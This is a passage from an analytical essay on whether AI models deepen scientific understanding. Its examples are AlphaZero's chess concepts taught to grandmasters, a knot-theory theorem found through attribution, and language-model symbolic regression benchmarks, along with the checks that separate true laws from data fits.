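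For each position, a layer of AlphaZero's network produces a list of thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a set of weights that turns this list into a single score. They looked for weights that scored AlphaZero's chosen line of play higher, at every step, than lines it had considered and rejected. For example, if the lists were (2, 5, 1) for the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) for a rejected one, a weight of 1 on the middle number and 0 on the others would work, giving scores of 5 and 3. The method favors weights that are mostly zero.

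This produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless. To filter them, Schut and colleagues took an early, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving each concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also removed concepts that were no easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games, which eliminated 27.1 percent of the rest.

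Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

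In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to that square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen and still stand better, a sacrifice that loses if the pawn has not moved.

Overall, the grandmasters' success rate rose from 25 to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula, applied to the changes across concepts, gives at least 0.3. Even so, the gain is larger than chance would usually produce.

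The cause of the gain is less clear. No grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. They did run the same comparison on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions.

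The grandmasters also never received a description of any concept, and the researchers found the concepts hard to put into words. The players seem to have gained a skill, as an apprentice does by watching an expert. De Regt counts such skill as part of understanding, but the players gained no theory they could write down and pass on.

Chess also avoids most of Oh and Jin's problem. AlphaZero's strength is good evidence that its plans work, and players can test a plan on the board, whereas a biologist who finds a pattern inside a network still has to check whether cells follow it. Networks may also move further from human ideas as they play better. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to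 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones.

### A theorem about knots

Mathematicians have turned an attribution into something they could write down. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Some of its properties are algebraic, such as a whole number called the signature, σ. Others, such as volume, describe the geometry of the space around the loop. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected that the two kinds of property were related in some undiscovered way.

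They trained a network to predict the signature from a long list of geometric measurements. It was right for 78 percent of new knots, compared with a baseline of 25 percent, so there was probably a relationship to find. They then used gradient attribution to rank the measurements:

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

The value rᵢ measures how strongly small changes in one measurement, xᵢ, affect the network's loss, L. The three measurements with the largest rᵢ were a length λ and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, all of which describe the shape of the space close to the knot. A new network that received only these three did as well as the original.

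The mathematicians combined λ and μ into one quantity, the real part of λ/μ, which they named the natural slope. A linear formula using only the slope was also right 78 percent of the time, so they no longer needed the network. They conjectured that the difference between 2σ and the slope is always less than a fixed multiple of the volume plus a constant.

Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but it was false. The mathematicians constructed special knots that broke it. They then added another measurement that had ranked highly, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space contains very short loops, and proved that

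|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

for some constant c and every knot with this kind of geometry. The attribution told them where to look, and the proof provided the outside support that Oh and Jin ask for. Without it, they might have kept believing a false statement that fitted more than a million knots.

### Testing an explanation in the laboratory

Biologists can check what a model suggests with experiments rather than proofs. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues tested whether 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. They trained networks on the results and used the networks to screen about 12 million more compounds. To explain each promising prediction, a search program looked for a small part of the molecule that was enough to give a high predicted activity. The team then tested 283 compounds. Those that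 worked against the bacterium were more likely to belong to the groups that these explanations had picked out, and one group reduced drug-resistant infections in mice.

The experiments supported the claim that those parts of the molecules matter. The team had to investigate separately, in the laboratory, how the compounds harm bacteria.

A 2025 study of Evo 2, a network trained on DNA from all the main branches of life, found internal patterns that matched known features of genomes, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes. Nobody had labelled these features for the network, but the researchers could recognise the patterns because biologists had already mapped the features, just as physicists could recognise invariant mass.

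### Solutions that physicists cannot follow

The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program, Melvin, that searched for ways to arrange lasers, crystals and other optical parts to produce unusual quantum states. One of its designs puzzled Krenn, who eventually recognised it as an extension of a simpler arrangement from the early 1990s. He and his colleagues turned the idea into a general method that physicists could use without the program. In 2025 Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published more than 50 computer-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors that outperformed the best existing plans in simulations. They worked out the ideas behind some of the designs.

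Physicists know what every mirror and laser in these designs does and can calculate how the whole detector will perform, so the designs are not black boxes in the usual sense. But physicists may not know the idea that makes the arrangement work. A solution can therefore be hard to understand even when people can read every part of it.

In a 2022 article that Boge and de Regt discuss, Krenn and colleagues distinguish a program that reveals patterns or inspires people from one that understands something itself. They propose a test for such understanding in which a human or artificial teacher explains a theory to a student, and a referee questions both. By their test, the teacher has understood the theory if the referee cannot distinguish the quality of the teacher's explanations from that of the student's.

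Kristian Barman, de Regt and colleagues suggest that a referee should ask what happens, why it happens, and what would happen if something were different. These questions could measure how much a person has learned from a machine. They do not help if a network's concepts are so unlike human ones that no teacher can explain them, and Boge and de Regt accept that this may happen.

### Believing that one understands

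People can also be wrong about how much they have learned. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that AI tools could lead researchers to "produce more but understand less". Scientists who use an accurate model may mistake its predictive success for their own understanding. They may also believe they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tool. And they may treat the tool as neutral, although its training data and design reflect particular people's choices.

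Written rules do not remove the first of these risks, the illusion of understanding. Psychologists discovered it in people who thought they knew how zips and flush toilets worked until someone asked them to explain. A student who can recite T = 2π√(L/g) may be just as mistaken about how well they understand pendulums. Barman and colleagues' questions would reveal the illusion in both the student and the scientist who relies on a network. Schut and colleagues had a similar safeguard, because they tested the grandmasters on new puzzles and did not have to rely on their descriptions of AlphaZero's ideas as "clever" and "very interesting".

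Testing whether a whole field has narrowed its questions is harder, because an exam covers only what the examiner thinks to ask. Messeri and Crockett base their warning mainly on research about how people think and how scientific communities work, and do not measure a loss of understanding among scientists who use AI. Researchers could look for such a loss by giving the same what-if questions to scientists who work with networks and scientists who study the same phenomenon without them.

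## Whether recovered equations are the right ones

The first conjecture that mathematicians drew from the knot network was short and fitted several large datasets, but it was false. An equation that a computer recovers from measurements can fail in the same way, and scientists can rarely prove whether it is right. Supporters of equation recovery say that a readable formula deserves more trust than a network. That depends on how many other formulas fit the same data and what people do to rule them out.

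### Rival formulas

Suppose a program has data for a pendulum that never swings beyond 0.5 radians (29 degrees), and must find how the pull toward the vertical depends on the angle. The right answer is sin θ, but the cubic formula θ − θ³/6 differs from it by less than 0.0003 over this range. At 3 radians, when the weight is nearly upside down, sin θ is 0.14 and the cubic formula gives −1.5. The negative value means that gravity would push the weight upward. If the cubic formula were true, a pendulum on a rigid rod would balance at 140 degrees instead of 180.

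Noise makes it harder to choose between the equations. If each reading has a random error of 0.001, an experimenter needs about a hundred readings near 0.5 radians to notice a gap of 0.0003. A search program would also adjust the rival's two coefficients to fit the data, which can shrink the largest gap to less than 0.00002. Detecting a gap that small would take tens of thousands of readings.

Different equations can fit even perfect data equally well when nobody has measured the quantity that would distinguish them. When a patient swallows a drug, the gut absorbs it at one rate and the body removes it from the blood at another. Suppose the rates are 2 and 0.5 per hour. If we swap them and assume that the drug spreads through a quarter of the volume, we get exactly the same curve for its concentration in the blood. Taking more blood samples after a swallowed dose wouldn't show which version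 is right, but injecting the drug into a vein would, because that bypasses absorption. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes a test of this kind for AI agents. It keeps one law fixed and changes only what the agent can observe, so that the data determine the law in one version of the test and provably do not in the other.

The choice of coordinates can also create rival equations. Someone who films a one-metre pendulum might record the weight's horizontal and vertical distances from the pivot, x and y. These always satisfy x² + y² = 1, so y and x²y + y³ are equal in every frame, and no amount of film can distinguish a law containing one from a law containing the other. Using the angle as the only coordinate removes this problem.

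### When the data determine the equation

For some equations, mathematicians can prove what a search will recover. Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026), in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, consider a quantity u that varies in space and time, such as a temperature, and obeys an unknown law

∂u/∂t = f(u, ∂u/∂x, ...)

They represent f by a symbolic network, which combines ratios of polynomials with functions that the user chooses, such as sines. Its weights can therefore be written out as a formula. The computer looks for u and f together by minimising

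λ × (violation of the equation) + μ × (misfit to the measurements) + (penalty on large weights)

The proof has demanding conditions. The network must be able to express a valid law exactly. The measurements must become complete, and their noise must shrink to zero. λ and μ must grow without limit, but μ must grow slowly enough that μ times the noise still goes to zero. The computer must also find the true minimum each time, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

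Under these conditions, the fitted u approaches the real one, and the fitted formulas approach laws that have the smallest penalty among those u obeys. The true law may not be among them. To guarantee that it is recovered, Morina and colleagues also need identifiability, which means that no other law fits the same u.

In one example, the data fit more than one equation. If u = e^(x−t), its slope ∂u/∂x equals u, and its rate of change ∂u/∂t is −u. This u therefore obeys both ∂u/∂t = −u, which describes decay in place, and ∂u/∂t = −∂u/∂x, which describes a pattern that moves to the right without shrinking. It also obeys any mixture of the two, such as ∂u/∂t = −½u − ½∂u/∂x. Preferring the simplest equation does not settle which is right, because the sizes of the coefficients add up to 1 in all three cases. The program returned −0.982u − 0.016∂u/∂x, which is almost pure decay. An experimenter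 could tell the equations apart by starting with a single bump and watching whether it shrinks or moves.

In another example only one law fits:

∂u/∂t = u + 2∂u/∂x

Here the program returned

1.006u + 2.116∂u/∂x − 0.005(∂u/∂x)² − 0.535

Morina and colleagues say this equation closely matches the true law. It does where the slope is large, but where the slope is 1, the terms after the first add up to 1.58 instead of 2. Two of the four terms are also false, even though the researchers added less than 0.01 percent noise. So even when the data determine the law, a real search may return something a little different.

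Researchers can sometimes check in advance whether they face this problem. If the law is a weighted sum of known terms, the data determine it only when no term is a weighted sum of the others. The first example fails this condition because u and its slope were identical. *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (2024) provides tests that work with noisy data and can also show when the data are too noisy to decide.

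### Benchmarks that language models cannot recite

SRBench, a benchmark that William La Cava and colleagues published in 2021, tested 14 symbolic regression methods on 252 problems, 130 of which had a known formula. With clean data, AI Feynman found the exact formula 53 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as the next method. Once the noise reached 1 percent, four other methods did better.

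Many of those formulas come from Feynman's lectures and are discussed in language models' training data. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) warns that a language model's high score on such a benchmark may partly reflect memory. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) tried to prevent this with 239 new problems. Of these, 111 rearrange a known equation to solve for a different variable, as one might turn T = 2π√(L/g) into a formula for g. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. The best method at the time scored 31 percent.

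Scores have risen quickly. *SR-Scientist* (Xia et al., 2026) had a language model write code to analyse the data and test its equations, and beat earlier methods by 6 to 35 percentage points. AI科技评论's *清华 AI4S 新突破* (2026) reports October results for SRHarness, a system from the Tsinghua laboratory that made ND2. SRHarness gives a language model tools for fitting and searching, and keeps a lasting record of each candidate formula and the evidence for it. The table shows how many of the 111 rearranged equations each system recovered, with and without being told the scientific background and what the variables meant. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

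| System | Language model | With background | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRHarness | DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 104 | 81 |
| SR-Scientist | DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 69 | 44 |
| Codex | DeepSeek-V4 Flash | not given | 23 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | not given | 76 |

SRHarness recovered 81 equations from the numbers alone, 23 fewer than when it also had the background. Not all of that drop implies that it was recalling memorized equations, since a human chemist would also do worse without knowing which column was the temperature. Even without the background, it recovered far more equations than any method did in 2025 with full descriptions.

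Changing a law guards against a language model recalling it better than rearranging the law does. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 118 research problems from six disciplines and changed the structure of each published formula. In a law for earthquake shaking, for example, they added a term for energy that the ground absorbs with distance. They built a simulator for each altered law, with noise modelled on the real data. A language model then chose which experiments to run within a budget and submitted a formula.

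GPT-6 was the best of 14 models and recovered the complete law in 42 percent of the problems. On average, the 14 models found the published part of the law 92 percent of the time when all of them could recite it, and 61 percent when none could. They found the complete law 12 to 13 percent of the time in either case, so memory helped them find the published part but not the new part.

The same models also tried to improve on the published formulas using real data, and a separate check tested whether the results made scientific sense. When two models' formulas for the same problem fitted the data unequally well, the better-fitting one was also the more scientifically valid in only 53.6 percent of pairs, counting ties as half, which is little better than chance. On one nuclear-physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

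Even the right law may leave out the mechanism, as Kepler's laws did. The Tsinghua group's MechBench scores the two separately. According to AI科技评论, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the law in 35 percent of its core problems and the hidden mechanism in about 14 percent. *EurekaBench* (2026) similarly found that the strongest AI agents were about as accurate as human scientists in their predictions but scored much lower for insight.

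### Formulas for perovskites

In research, the correct equation is not known in advance. *Discovery of Interpretable Physical Laws in Materials via Language-Model-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for formulas that predict the properties of perovskites, a family of crystals used in solar cells and catalysts. A language model uses descriptions of the available quantities to pick those that make physical sense, and sets limits on the length of the search. PySR then generates the formulas, and the language model is given the 15 best results so far before it chooses again. Narrowing the choice of quantities made the search space about 100,000 times smaller.

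For the bulk modulus, a crystal's resistance to being squeezed, they chose this formula from the resulting list:

B₀ = −EA/IP + 0.51 × ((n + 25.7)/a − EN) − 1.75

Here a is the crystal's lattice spacing and n is the charge number of one metal ion. EA, IP and EN measure how strongly the other metal attracts or holds electrons. Guan and colleagues tested the formula on ten crystals unlike most of the training data, and its typical error was half that of the better of two neural networks.

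This is good evidence that the formula is a useful approximation, but it is not a law. At very large lattice spacings, the crystal should offer almost no resistance, but the formula gives a negative value, meaning the crystal would swell when squeezed. The formula also subtracts a pure number from something divided by a length, which makes sense only if the constants contain hidden units. Guan and colleagues describe the spacing term as a straight-line approximation to a curve, which works because the spacing is always close to 4 ångströms.

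Their search for a formula for catalytic activity shows how little a small dataset can decide. They had 18 materials, and found several formulas that used only μ, a ratio describing the geometry of the crystal. Two of them beat the previously published formula:

| μ | 3.81^μ | ln μ + 2.623 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.708 | 1.707 |
| 0.45 | 1.826 | 1.824 |
| 1.00 | 3.810 | 2.623 |

One formula rises ever faster and the other levels off, but around 0.4 no experiment could tell them apart. Formulas for the band gap, which determines what light a crystal absorbs, raise a similar problem. One contains a metal's number of outer electrons, and another contains the square root of that number. The electron number is always 1 or 11 in the data, and two values are not enough to determine the shape of a curve.

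### Whole models written by language models

A language model can also write an entire simulation. Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), from November, presents a three-step programme by Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl for constraining, building and interpreting scientific models with AI. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, explain the group's method for building them, ModelSMC. It keeps a population of candidate programs and repeats three steps:

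1. Drop the programs with low scores and copy those with high ones.
2. Have a language model rewrite some of the copies, using comments on how earlier versions performed.
3. Score each program by how probable it makes the observed data, averaged over all plausible values of its constants.

Averaging over settings in the last step lowers the scores of programs that can fit almost any data. Suppose program A has ten equally plausible settings, one of which gives the data a probability of 0.5 while the rest give zero. Its score is the average, 0.05. Program B has two equally plausible settings, which give probabilities of 0.4 and zero, so it scores 0.2. B scores higher even though A's best setting fits the data better.

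In one test, Wahl and colleagues took a published simulation of how the kidneys regulate potassium and replaced its rule for the hormone aldosterone with a constant. ModelSMC had to supply the missing rule from measurements of potassium and aldosterone at five times on each of four diets, or 40 numbers in all. In every run it settled on a narrow family of rules close to the original. Wahl and colleagues take the lack of strong alternatives as a sign that the data exclude other kinds of rule. However, ModelSMC could only consider rules that the language model proposed. The original dates from 2022, so the language model may also have seen it in training.

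The other test had no known answer. The standard equations for how a neuron fires do not quite match real recordings, so ModelSMC searched for ion channels (pores that let charge through the cell's membrane) that the equations might be missing. Using recordings from ten experiments, it favoured adding a slow potassium current in nine of ten runs. Several second channels worked about equally well alongside it, and the method reported them all instead of choosing one.

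That list of remaining alternatives is the method's main advantage. It did not improve the fit, and a simpler version that kept revising one program scored better on all three tasks in the comparison.

### Whether the source of a formula matters

Nobody can follow how a language model arrives at a formula, but defenders of these methods can say that this hardly matters, because anyone can work out the formula's consequences and compare them with measurements. Scorzato similarly accepts opaque networks that suggest drug molecules, because a laboratory will test each one.

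This argument is strong when the test is independent of the generator. In ModelSMC the test is only partly independent, because a neural network estimates the probabilities that decide which programs survive. Wahl and colleagues acknowledge that the network's errors could bias the result. The number of formulas tried also matters, because a search through enough wrong ones will find some that fit a small dataset by chance, just as a search through many unrelated variables will find some that correlate. Readers can't tell from the winning formula how many others the program tried, so they need to know the number or see the formula tested on data that the search didn't use.

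Critics can also object that people accept a readable formula too easily, because they can usually think of a reason for each term. Language models have a similar weakness. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) put AI agents in simulated worlds with altered physics. In one world, drag was not proportional to speed. All five agents that finished submitted laws that predicted well, but only one found the altered exponent. Another agent's analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, but the agent still chose proportional drag because it was simpler. The study had only 20 gradable trials, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

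The mistake would have been much harder to find in an opaque network. Anyone who read the formula could see that the agent had set the exponent to 1, and could then test that choice. A readable formula is easier to check, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it deserves little extra trust until someone checks it.

### Checks that separate a law from a fit

The most direct check is to test the formula under new conditions, preferably where the predictions of rival formulas differ most. For the pendulum, one release from 3 radians distinguishes the candidates better than thousands of small swings. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) automates this choice by having a language model propose models and a statistical method pick the next experiment. But a failed prediction does not always mean that the law has the wrong form. In the study of altered physics, agents found the changed exponent of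 gravity in four of five runs, but only one of the five passed a long-range prediction test, probably because small errors in the constants built up over many orbits.

Two checks need no new data. The first is whether the units match on both sides. This casts doubt on the bulk modulus formula but cannot distinguish sin θ from θ − θ³/6, because an angle in radians has no units. The second is whether the formula gives the right result in extreme or special cases where the answer is already known. For example, a full turn returns a pendulum to the same position, so adding 2π to the angle must leave the force unchanged, which is true of the sine but not the cubic. Both checks require a formula that people can read, or at least inputs that they can interpret.

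*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds broader signs of a deep law, such as uniting laws that had seemed separate and correctly predicting what would happen if something were different. The surest way to test such predictions is to intervene. If the slow potassium current in the neuron model is real, a drug that blocks those channels should change the cell's firing in the same way that deleting the current changes the model's. The ten recordings cannot test this because the channels were unblocked in all of them.
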